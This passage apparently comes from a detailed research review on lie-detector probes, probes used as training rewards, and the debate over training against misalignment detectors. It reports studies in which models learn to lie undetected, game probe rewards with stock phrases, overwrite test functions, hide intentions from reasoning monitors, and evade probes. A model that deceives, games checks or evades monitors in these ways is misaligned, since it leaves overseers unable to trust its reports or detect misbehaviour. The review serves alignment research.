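A detector that catches 95% of lies can still miss some that would earn high reward, yet GRPO stopped finding them. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to a shortage of examples. The preference data contained 58,500 pairs. If the detector caught 57% of the lies in these pairs, about 25,000 would go undetected, and the reward model could learn from them which lies the labellers like. At 95%, only about 2,900 would go undetected, so the reward model would learn little more than that labellers dislike lies, and the policy trained on it would learn the same.

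They tested the explanation by training the reward model on each reply's actual value (2, 1 or −1) instead of the labellers' noisy choices. This generally led to more deception at the same catch rate. With this reward model, GRPO produced models that lied roughly 90% of the time at a catch rate of 70% and roughly 25% of the time at a catch rate of 88%.

So honesty at high catch rates depended partly on a reward model that had failed to learn what the labellers preferred. This makes the result less reassuring for larger models, which need fewer examples to learn a pattern. But the detector also worked better on larger models, with its AUROC rising from 0.981 on a 1-billion-weight Llama model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-weight one. Cundy and Gleave trained full policies only up to 8 billion weights and found no clear effect of size.

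### The KL penalty

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a catch rate of about 68%, GRPO models with a weak penalty lied almost all the time, and a strong penalty sharply reduced the lying rate. The paper describes the rate as going towards zero as the penalty increases, but *Avoiding AI Deception*, another account of the same study, gives 25% at a coefficient of 0.5. At a catch rate of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty had no significant effect on DPO.

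The penalty discourages large changes from the reference model, whether or not they affect honesty. It helped because the reference model mostly told the truth, so becoming a habitual liar meant moving far from it. With a dishonest reference model, the same penalty would help preserve the lying. It also limits what else the model can learn, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong penalty would be practical for developers of the most advanced models, since reasoning training has used weaker and weaker ones.

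They recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method such as DPO that limits exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model, and separate monitoring that isn't used for labelling. A developer who wants GRPO's better performance with a light penalty therefore has to rely mainly on the detector.

### What counted as a lie

In the study, a reply counted as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it. This definition made lies easy to label, but it excluded lies about anything outside the conversation and misleading replies that contained no false statement.

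*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included Cundy and Gleave, showed that the measured rate of deception depends heavily on the definition. The team gave GPT-4o stricter instructions, which also counted leaving out important facts as deception. This raised the share of replies rated deceptive from 23.5% to 30% for the original 8-billion-weight Llama model, and from 57.5% to 74% for a version trained with a 70% catch rate. The two sets of instructions led to different verdicts on 33 of the trained model's replies, and a person who read those replies agreed with the stricter verdict in 28 cases. The first study therefore probably understated deception, especially for the models that training had made worse.

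The setting was also artificial. Hollinsworth and colleagues call it somewhat contrived in their summary, because a monitor that reads the conversation could easily spot these lies without a probe. A formula took the place of labellers, and every pair contained one truthful reply and one lie. In practice, labellers mostly compare replies that differ in other ways, such as how well they solve the user's problem. DolusChat has no measure of usefulness, so the experiments can't show whether the method makes a model less helpful.

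### Larger models

The follow-up repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues used an algorithm similar to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model. This made models of different sizes easier to compare.

With a catch rate of 99%, undetected lies made up 34% of replies from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. This decline with model size was clear in the Llama models at catch rates of 80% and above, though the team had the resources for only one run of the largest model at each setting. Deception changed more gradually with the catch rate than in the first study, probably because the KL control was different and the reward model was trained for less time.

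This is encouraging, but larger models also started out more honest. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive replies about 80% of the time, partly because they made things up, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's rate of undetected lies mattered about as much in predicting the final rate as the reward model's preference for such lies. At catch rates of 80% and below, that preference grew stronger in larger models, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the greater honesty of the reference models outweighed it. Larger models that started out less honest might not follow the same trend.

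Both teams also tried a version called SOLiD-Defer, which rejects every flagged reply without consulting an expert. With 60,000 pairs, a catch rate of 80% and 1% false alarms, this avoids 48,600 expert reviews. But a truthful reply that sets off the detector loses reward, so training can push even an honest model to learn what the detector responds to. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again when the catch rate went above 90% and false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this rise. In their runs, SOLiD-Defer left roughly 10–20% undetected lies at catch rates of 90% and above, about the same as the full method, and it still worked when the detector wrongly flagged half of the truthful replies.

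### Lies the detector hasn't seen

These catch rates are all for lies similar to the ones the detector was trained on. A developer may have no labelled lies for a new task and have to use a detector trained on another task. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with detectors trained on two other datasets, one of simple true and false statements and MASK, in which a system prompt pressures the model to lie. They set each detector to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. For the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the original detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful replies, and the other two flagged 3.7% and 14%. For the largest Qwen model, the false alarm rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%.

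The policies trained with borrowed detectors told about as few undetected lies as before, so the harm was mainly the added cost of expert review. With some 55,000 truthful replies in the training data, a false-alarm rate of 43% sends about 24,000 of them to experts unnecessarily, compared with about 1,000 at 1.9%. False alarms also rose sharply when the detector was trained on other models' writing but used to label the model's own replies. The team advises developers to train the detector on varied examples that match the policy's training data.

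The detector's failure to catch most spontaneous lies is more worrying. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually had to instruct the models themselves to deceive, but a minority of the lies came without an instruction. At its normal threshold, the detector flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-weight model and 2% from the 70-billion-weight one, although it separated instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly. If it catches 9% of a model's lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73, so lying is worthwhile even for a model that never explores. The team doesn't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle and several were close to the truth. But training is meant to remove spontaneous lies, and the catch rate for instructed lies is a poor guide to how many spontaneous ones the detector would catch.

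Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in another kind of detector in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected lies from open models in 12 settings, counting a reply as a candidate lie if it contradicted what the same model had said when asked neutrally. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, which shows how hard it is to tell a lie from confusion. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise lies, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half. AUROC reached 0.95 on the types used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

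A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would be close to useless for SOLiD. If the scores of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, that detector has to flag about 63% of truthful replies to catch 90% of lies. At an AUROC of 0.95, it has to flag about 15%. The same assumption gives 1.4% for Cundy and Gleave's detector, close to the 1% they measured. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models instead of fitting probes, so a probe might do better on unfamiliar lies. Before using a probe to label anything, a developer would need to measure its catch rate on kinds of lies left out of its training data, preferably including spontaneous ones.

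## Two probes used as rewards, one failure and one success

In the lie-detector experiments, the probe was used only to select which replies an expert would check. A developer can also use the probe's score as the reward, so that training reinforces whatever the probe scores highly. Two teams tried this in 2026. One team's model became much worse at the arithmetic puzzles it was supposed to solve. The other's made fewer false claims.

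### A probe that predicted correct answers

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project report, uses a puzzle called Countdown. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must use every number exactly once in an equation that reaches the target. A program checks the equation and awards 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is readable but wrong, and 0 if there is no readable equation.

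They started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion weights, that had already learned the task from examples. Training it on the program's rewards for 100 steps raised its accuracy from 29% to 55%. They then fitted a simple probe to its activations at the point where it finishes reasoning and is about to write an answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.98. The same method gave 0.97 on a model three times the size.

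The probe was useful for choosing among finished answers. When the model wrote 16 answers to each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model stopped sampling once an answer scored above 0.95, accuracy was 67.5% with an average of 6.3 answers per puzzle. If the model answered only when the probe's score was above 0.86, it answered about half of the puzzles and got 98% of those right.

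Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether the probe's direction affects the answers. They added the direction to the model's activations at three strengths, let the model continue writing, and compared the results with those from a random direction. Accuracy was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than with the random direction, and differences of this size could occur by chance in 97 trials.

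### When the score became the reward

Next, they replaced the program's verdict with the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. They did two runs of 100 steps, one starting from the model already trained on the program's rewards and the other from the model trained only on examples.

| Starting model | Probe's average score | Accuracy logged in training | Accuracy of first answer afterwards |
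|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the program's rewards | 0.45 → 0.99 | 57% → 32% | 55% → 24% |
| Trained on examples only | 0.47 → 0.99 | 30% → 17% | 29% → 7% |

The losses of 25 and 22 points in the report's summary come from different columns of this table. When both are measured by the first answer, the losses are 31 and 22 points.

Accuracy also fell at different times in the two runs. In the run from the better model, it stayed between 52% and 58% for the first 40 steps while the probe's score climbed to 0.69. Accuracy then fell to 39% by step 60, when the score had reached 0.95. A developer who stopped checking after 30 steps would have missed the failure. In the other run, accuracy fell to 19% within 20 steps. The probe had been trained on the better model's answers, so this run started with text that was less like the probe's training data.

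Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the style of the reasoning. In the probe's training data, correct answers tended to follow tidy, structured reasoning, and the probe had no set of tidy but wrong solutions to learn the difference from. They counted seven markers of this style, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and words such as "verified". Responses from the model trained on the program's rewards averaged 2.0 markers, and the number of markers had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. In the second probe-reward run, responses averaged 4.3 markers and all had at least three, but only 8% were correct, and the correlation was 0.03.

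For example, one puzzle asked for 25 from the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68. The model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. According to Yeung and Ramaswamy, the model opened every response of this kind by promising to analyse the problem step by step.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. They compared the second run's final model with the model trained on the program's rewards, not with the model the run had started from, so some of the style may have been there all along. They also didn't test whether adding the markers to wrong solutions raised the probe's score. In the other run, the model learned to write many answers to each puzzle instead, so the probe probably had more than one weakness.

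They then repeated the activation test on the final model from the first run. At one strength, adding the probe's direction gave 25.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for a random direction. Adding a different direction that also predicts correctness, but that training hadn't rewarded, gave accuracy 1.5 points lower than a random one. They conclude that training gave the probe's direction some control over the answers, which it had lacked before.

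I would be cautious about that conclusion even with a larger sample, and this one is small. Accuracy with no added direction was 23.7%, and adding the probe's direction raised it by only 1.6 points. Most of the 8.3-point gap between the probe's direction and the random one came from the random direction lowering accuracy. At a higher strength, the probe's direction did 5 points worse than the random one. If the two sets of trials were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time.

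### Safer ways to use the same probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three designs that give the probe less influence over the reward:

- Multiply the program's score by the probe's score. A wrong answer then earns at most 0.1, however tidy its reasoning.
- Have the model write eight answers, discard the four with the lowest probe scores, and reward the others according to the program's verdict.
- Use the probe only to set the standard of comparison. The training algorithm normally compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same puzzle. This design replaces that average with the average of the other answers' probe scores.

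For answer i, the third design gives a learning signal of

r(i) − average over the other answers j of probe(j),

where r(i) is the program's score. An answer's own probe score doesn't appear in its own signal, so it gains nothing by pleasing the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but didn't test it.

Neither of the other two, multiplication and selection, caused a collapse. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with multiplication and 59.8% with selection, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. The differences aren't statistically significant when the analysis counts one response per puzzle. Selection also halved the average number of answers the model wrote per response, from 1.83 to 0.91.

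All three designs need the program that checks the answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that such designs matter most for tasks with no reliable checker, such as open-ended writing, but a developer would first need a substitute for the program on those tasks. Their results also come from a student project with one kind of puzzle and one training algorithm. They tested the probe as a reward only on the smallest model, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would learn to solve the puzzles or find a way around the probe even sooner.

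### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success reducing false claims, often called hallucinations. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with about 12 billion weights, using a method they called reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

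Their prompts asked for long answers full of facts about subjects such as medicine, law and history. The original Gemma made about 64 checkable claims per answer, of which 17 or 18 were false. Another model can check such claims by searching the web, but checking every response in a training run this way is expensive. Prasad and colleagues instead paid for a large set of checks once and fitted probes to the results.

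They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about 5 million claims from some 77,000 of Gemma's answers and check them with web search. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and couldn't settle the rest. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded most of its attempts to correct or withdraw one. These labels produced four probes, which the pipeline uses in order:

1. **Locate.** A probe marks the parts of the answer that make a checkable claim (AUROC 0.88).
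2. **Classify.** Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false (AUROC 0.94). The pipeline flags claims with an estimate of at least 0.7.
3. **Respond.** A prompt tells the model that a grader has questioned the claim. The model chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation of the answer that does so.
4. **Score.** One probe estimates whether a correction really fixed the false claim, and another does the same for retractions (AUROC 0.88 for each). Their estimates supply the main part of the reward.

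In one answer, the trained model called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, as a player and a coach. It then stopped to check this and wrote that he had won seven titles, all as a player.

The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text written by the model being trained. The copy also judged the text. A response received −0.2 if it was unreadable or badly formatted, and 0 if it was vague, mentioned the correction exercise or maintained a claim. Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, because retractions are easier than corrections, and added an adjustable penalty that kept them to about 40% of the total. They also used a KL penalty and updated its reference model during training.

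The adjustable penalty was probably important. After 60 steps, the model successfully withdrew 50% of the false claims that the probes had detected but fixed only 3%, slightly fewer than before training. By step 360, it withdrew 36% and fixed 17%, for a combined success rate of 52%, compared with 17% for the original model.

### How much of the improvement needs the probes

The paper's main result, a 58% reduction in false claims, is for the whole system, with the probes still running while the model answers. The model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the retraction or correction probe helps choose one. The averages below come from 999 test questions and three training runs.

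| System | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, without probes | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with its responses inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| Same system, adjusted for what the responses resolved or got wrong | 7.4 |

The adjustment in the last row subtracts the 3.1 false claims per answer that the responses fixed or withdrew, and adds the 0.9 true claims that they wrongly disputed.

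Without the probes at run time, the trained model made only 10% fewer false claims than the original. Inserting the responses into the answer accounts for another 35 percentage points, because the model makes fewer false claims once its answer contains a correction. The remaining 13 points come from the responses' direct effect on the flagged claims.

Much of the reduction in false claims doesn't require the reward. When Prasad and colleagues ran the original Gemma, without their training, with the same probes and inserted its responses, false claims fell by 31%. The trained model reached 57% with a single response to each flagged claim, so training added about 26 percentage points. Choosing among 32 responses added 1 more point.

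The improvement doesn't seem to come from saying less. Without the probes, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 50.9% of comparisons, Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's. Its scores on ten standard tests were within about a point of the original's, except for MMLU, which fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

### Costs and side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 of Gemma's responses. If each call needed one search, the labels would have cost about $58,000 at the same price per search. Including them would reduce the saving on a single training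 run from ninetyfold to between fivefold and sixfold, although later runs could reuse the probes.

Training Gemma on its own written grades of its responses, a simpler alternative to using probes, made it produce more false claims in an earlier version of the project. The written grades were also less useful for choosing among responses. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each detected claim, selecting with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% when selecting with the written grades. The activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from the written grades.

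The probes still worked after training. They detected about 61% of the trained model's false claims, compared with 62% of the original model's. When they helped choose among 32 responses, the success rate was 55% whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web summary of the paper, takes this as encouraging but calls it "only a first data point".

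This test would detect a change in the model's activations, but not wording that misleads the probes on both models. Gemini also rated the trained model's responses as better, which is evidence against misleading wording. However, Gemini had supplied the probes' labels, so the probes could have learned its mistakes, and the final evaluation would then count those mistakes as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

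The reward also had the side effect of making the model abandon true claims. About one in eight of the claims the probes flagged was true. The model stood by 37% of these before training and almost none afterwards, because maintaining a claim never earned any reward. The 58% figure already counts these mistakes, but a model that gives in whenever someone questions it could cause trouble in other settings.

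In about 3% of answers, the interruptions derailed the model. When asked about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. For the rest of the answer, it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

### Why the outcomes may have differed

The two experiments differ in almost every important respect.

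| | Yeung and Ramaswamy | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded task | Solve an arithmetic puzzle | Correct or withdraw a claim flagged as false |
| Model size | 0.5 billion weights | 12 billion weights |
| Reward probes | One linear probe, AUROC 0.98 | Two attention-based probes, AUROC 0.88 |
| Activations read | A copy of the latest model, replaced each round | The original model, frozen throughout |
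| Extra checks | Small KL penalty | Checks on the text, reward caps, a limit on retractions, KL penalty |
| Honest success at the start | 29% or 57% of puzzles | 69% of the original model's retractions were sound |

The more accurate probe made the worse reward, so accuracy before training didn't predict which one would work.

Goodfire emphasises running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. If the probe reads the model being trained, the score can rise because the text has changed or because the same text now produces different activations. A frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, which removes the second possibility. But the model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe, as it can with any other reward model.

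Yeung and Ramaswamy's method was in between. Their copy stayed fixed within each round of training but was updated to match the model between rounds. The bad habits they found, such as stock phrases or repeated answers, were visible in the text, so a permanently frozen copy might have rewarded them too. Goodfire also points out that training couldn't adjust the weights directly through the probe, but this was also true of the Countdown experiment, where the probe only supplied a score.

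I find it more convincing that the results differed because honest success was harder in one task than in the other, though the evidence doesn't settle it. A small model that can't solve a puzzle can still write "step by step" before a wrong equation. In Goodfire's task, a model that doesn't know the name of Grace Kelly's mother can honestly withdraw the name it gave and earn a reward of up to 0.65. Good behaviour was easy there, and the checks on the text reduced the reward for some of the alternatives.

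Neither team isolated these factors. Prasad and colleagues didn't report a comparable run in which the probes read the model in training, or one without the checks on the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't try using the probe on a permanently frozen copy of the model. They suggest fitting the probe to solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, but haven't tested whether such a probe would still predict correctness or would work better as a reward. Model size, the type of probe and the KL penalty could also have mattered.

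*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) varies which model's activations supply the score, using a version of Countdown where the model can cheat by making prohibited tool calls. The score comes from either a frozen copy or the current model. When it comes from the current model, training runs either with or without adjusting the weights directly through the score. Comparing these setups can help isolate the effect of freezing the copy, but the score is used to discourage a forbidden action rather than to reward correct answers.

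### Penalising reward hacking with a probe

A probe can also supply a penalty alongside an ordinary reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this with three tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, while the probe read that model's activations. They ran each experiment ten times.

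In the programming task, a solution earned 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing the tests. The model could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests, and without a monitor it learned to do so in every run. A penalty based on a deception probe failed to prevent this in most runs, and the model ended up slightly worse at programming than before training. It first learned kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also changed in a way that lowered the probe's score.

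To find out how much the pattern of errors mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave the model nothing to exploit. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, cheating earns an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

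while an honest attempt earns about 1.25. A real probe that misses one particular kind of cheating lets the model earn 3.5 every time it uses that kind.

Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but changed the activations more. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers. Discarding the responses the probe flagged, instead of penalising them, stopped the activations from drifting but still allowed the kinds of cheating the probe missed.

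Results on the other two tasks were mixed. In a medical task whose reward partly favoured agreeing with patients, Wong and colleagues used a more sensitive threshold, included easier questions and discarded flagged responses. This cut sycophantic answers by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

The same changes did little in the short-biography task, which is the closest to Goodfire's experiment. The reward counted detail twice as heavily as truth, and the model learned to invent dates, places and awards. The probe had caught 68% of false claims in its own training data but caught only about 30% of the responses that gamed the reward in this way. Even with the improved design, the share of supported claims fell from 23% before training to 11% after. Goodfire's reward gave no credit for extra detail, so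 its probes didn't have to outweigh an incentive to make things up.

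## Train on a signature or keep it as a check

Some AI safety researchers object to using probes as rewards even when the model improves, as it did in Goodfire's experiment. Developers need ways to detect misbehavior, and these researchers worry that a probe used in training may no longer reliably detect it.

### The "most forbidden technique"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts better and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. In Yudkowsky's words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes this passage in its review of the dispute.

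In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule. Developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what they find by studying that method, for example by reading the chain of thought or fitting a probe. He called breaking this rule the most forbidden technique, because developers who do so lose the ability to see how the model works when they most need it.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training uses some proxy for good behaviour, such as a rater's opinion of a reply. Internals might be worse proxies than outputs, or better ones for some purposes, and only experiments can show which. Suppose one model behaves well because it has good aims and another because it detects that someone is watching. If their outputs in training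 are identical, a reward based only on outputs can't favour the first model, but a reward that uses internals might.

Nanda also argues that a detector only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn, because training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. This fits the contrast between the Countdown and Goodfire experiments in the previous section.

Bronson Schoen replied in a comment that the point of the rule is to keep a detector that training hasn't touched. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. But if a developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears from view, there is nothing deeper to check. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and he thinks the burden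 should be on the companies to show that it doesn't.

Nanda answered that "internals" covers many things. If simple linear probes stop working, more complex ones might still work, and a probe for one concept might fail while others keep working. He also doubted that interpretability was good enough to be worth protecting as a test, since he didn't trust any existing lie detector.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a narrower rule. Developers may train on any measure as long as they test the result with another that they kept out of training and that isn't closely similar to the first. This seems the most workable version of the rule. It addresses most of Schoen's concern without ruling out Nanda's research. Goodfire's experiment followed it only roughly, because Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades.

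Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also suggests using detectors to develop ways of removing misalignment, perhaps even by training against them. It notes that this is more useful the more robust the detector is.

The question has become more pressing. Nanda expected engineering difficulties to keep developers from training the most advanced models on their internals for some time, though another participant in the discussion estimated that the work would take a few days. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition of or partnership with Goodfire. The talks show commercial interest in the company at the centre of the dispute, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI trains its models this way.

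### Ten per cent or fifty

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott uses a calculation to defend keeping detectors as tests. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and one in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one with the aims the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

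Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models, of which 100 are aligned, and runs the test only at the end. Ninety of the aligned models pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. Discarding the 820 models that fail, only 10 of which are aligned, therefore raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%.

Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test, and any misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that change. If it does, all 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are aligned, so the share stays at 10%. MacDermott doesn't claim to have proved the 10% figure, because it depends on the path training takes, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule.

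He compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence until somebody can, and that person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation. The Countdown results were much the same, with accuracy rising when the probe was used to pick among finished answers and falling when it was used as the reward.

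Keeping the test out of training doesn't help much if the test is weak or aligned models are rare. If one model in a hundred is aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as others to pass the test, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Several weak tests can make up for this if they fail independently. Passing seven such tests would multiply the odds that a model is aligned by 2⁷, or 128, which raises the share to 56%.

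A commenter also pointed out that ideas for alignment probably succeed or fail together. This matters because the developer keeps trying until a model passes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is fairly easy and 20% of the ideas work, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that none do. The average is still 10%, and if the very first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But in the hard case, a misaligned model will eventually pass. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes ends up with an aligned one only 35% of the time, and if the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is 19%. A long run of failures is a reason to distrust the ideas, and therefore the model that finally passes.

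Real developers look at which models failed and choose their next idea accordingly, not at random, so the test slowly influences what they build. MacDermott accepts this, but notes that in ordinary machine learning this kind of overfitting to a held-out test is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

### When training on the test is better

Another comment on MacDermott's essay objects that a developer shouldn't look only at what training does to the test. It may also change how many models are aligned. In odds form, Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

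odds of being aligned after a pass = (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass) × odds of being aligned before the test.

In MacDermott's example, this is (0.9/0.1) × (1/9) = 1, or even odds. Training on the test makes the first fraction smaller, because more misaligned models pass. But if some models pass by becoming aligned, the odds before the test go up. The table compares his example with two invented cases in which training has made the test almost useless.

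| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Trained on, small benefit | 30% | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| Trained on, large benefit | 60% | 100% | 90% | 63% |

With a test this damaged, training on it is better only if doing so raises the share of aligned models above about 47%. In the small-benefit case, training triples the share but leaves it below that threshold, so keeping the test as a check is better.

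The choice also depends on budget. When the test stays out of training, only 18% of models pass, so a developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. Few can afford that for their largest models. A developer who will release the first model whatever its result should care only about the share of models aligned before the test, and would do better with either kind of training. But that developer gives up the main benefit of testing, which is being able to reject a bad model.

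Nobody knows these numbers for real models, and they could depend a lot on when in training the test is used. A weak model early in training may be unable to fool the test, so that behaving well is the easiest way to pass, and good habits learned then might last. A capable model late in training may be able to pass by changing only what the test measures. If so, a developer should train on one test early and keep a different one to check the model at the end.

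A cheaper way to raise the share is to test small trial models and drop the training ideas that keep producing failures. The developer learns from the test without rewarding any model for passing it.

### Measures that fail together

A developer who has trained on one measure needs another to check the result, and that check is less useful if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose the 1,000 models that training has taught to pass MacDermott's test are given a second test, which was equally accurate before training. If the training hasn't affected the second test's accuracy, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass, so aligned models are again 50% of those that pass. But if the training also taught half of the misaligned models that would have failed the second test to pass it, 495 misaligned models pass alongside the 90 aligned ones, and the aligned share is only 15%.

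Two measures can make unrelated mistakes on today's models and still get worse together when training pushes on one of them, so unrelated mistakes beforehand aren't enough to show that one can check the other. The direct test is to train against one detector and then see how well the others catch the misbehaviour that remains. The experimental evidence so far is patchy.

Outputs and reasoning are not fully separate, because penalising what a model's outputs mention can also remove it from the reasoning, as described earlier. But evading two monitors at once can be much harder than evading one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden weaknesses into code. The model learned to use its reasoning to succeed against a monitor that saw only the code, and also against one that saw both the code and the reasoning. When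 it faced both monitors together, it couldn't use its reasoning to do better without triggering the one that read it. This result is encouraging for training on several different measures, but a developer who trains on both monitors has neither left to keep as a check.

The same essay reports a related point by Josh Levy about OpenAI's 2025 experiment, in which penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning only led it to hide them. OpenAI had deliberately kept the model's actions from the monitor, so the model could escape the penalty just by hiding its intentions. If the monitor had also had access to the actions, honest work might have been the easier option.

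Probes and readers of a model's text seem to fail in at least partly different ways. FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat by hardcoding the expected answers, and penalized them when a deception probe flagged them. Some models got past the probe by justifying the cheating in their output, which a person reading the text could have spotted fairly easily. When the probe penalty and the KL penalty were both strong enough, the models became honest instead.

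The same study found that a probe can stop working even if nobody trains on it. After reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had also become more likely to call this kind of cheating acceptable, so perhaps they no longer represented it as deception. A developer who keeps a probe out of the reward therefore still has to measure its accuracy again on the finished model.

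Training on text about a held-out measure can also make that measure unreliable. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, models trained on documents describing chain-of-thought monitors or the design of evaluations evaded monitors and scored as safer on benchmarks. This happened without any reward from the monitors or benchmarks. A developer who wants to keep a test independent should therefore also keep descriptions of it out of the training data.

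*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect shared failures. A model computes with numbers and translates to and from language only at its input and output. Monitors that read its reasoning and probes that look for concepts named in words both rely on the language matching the computation, so both can fail if it doesn't. Mickens recommends adding protections that don't depend on reading the model, such as tracking the data it produces and blocking that data from parts of the system it should never affect. These protections complement a detector by limiting what a misaligned model can do, but they can't show whether the model is misaligned.

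### Frozen and retrained probes

A developer who trains on a probe can keep it fixed or refit it periodically as the model changes. This is separate from the choice of whether the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, as in Goodfire's experiment. Refitting keeps the probe accurate, so it probably makes the training work better, but Nanda is more worried about refitted probes. With a fixed probe, the model can come to represent something slightly differently so that the probe misses it, and a new probe fitted after training will probably find it again. If the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, the probe keeps detecting these small changes, and training starts to favour models that are hard to probe at all.

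A commenter doubted that another round adds much danger, because a model that has shifted its representations once in a way that a new probe could follow will probably do the same next time. Nanda answered that repeated rounds put much more pressure on the model to become unreadable. Who is right depends on the risk per round. If each round carries an independent 2% chance that no later probe will work, the chance over 50 rounds is 64%. At 0.1% per round, it is 5%.

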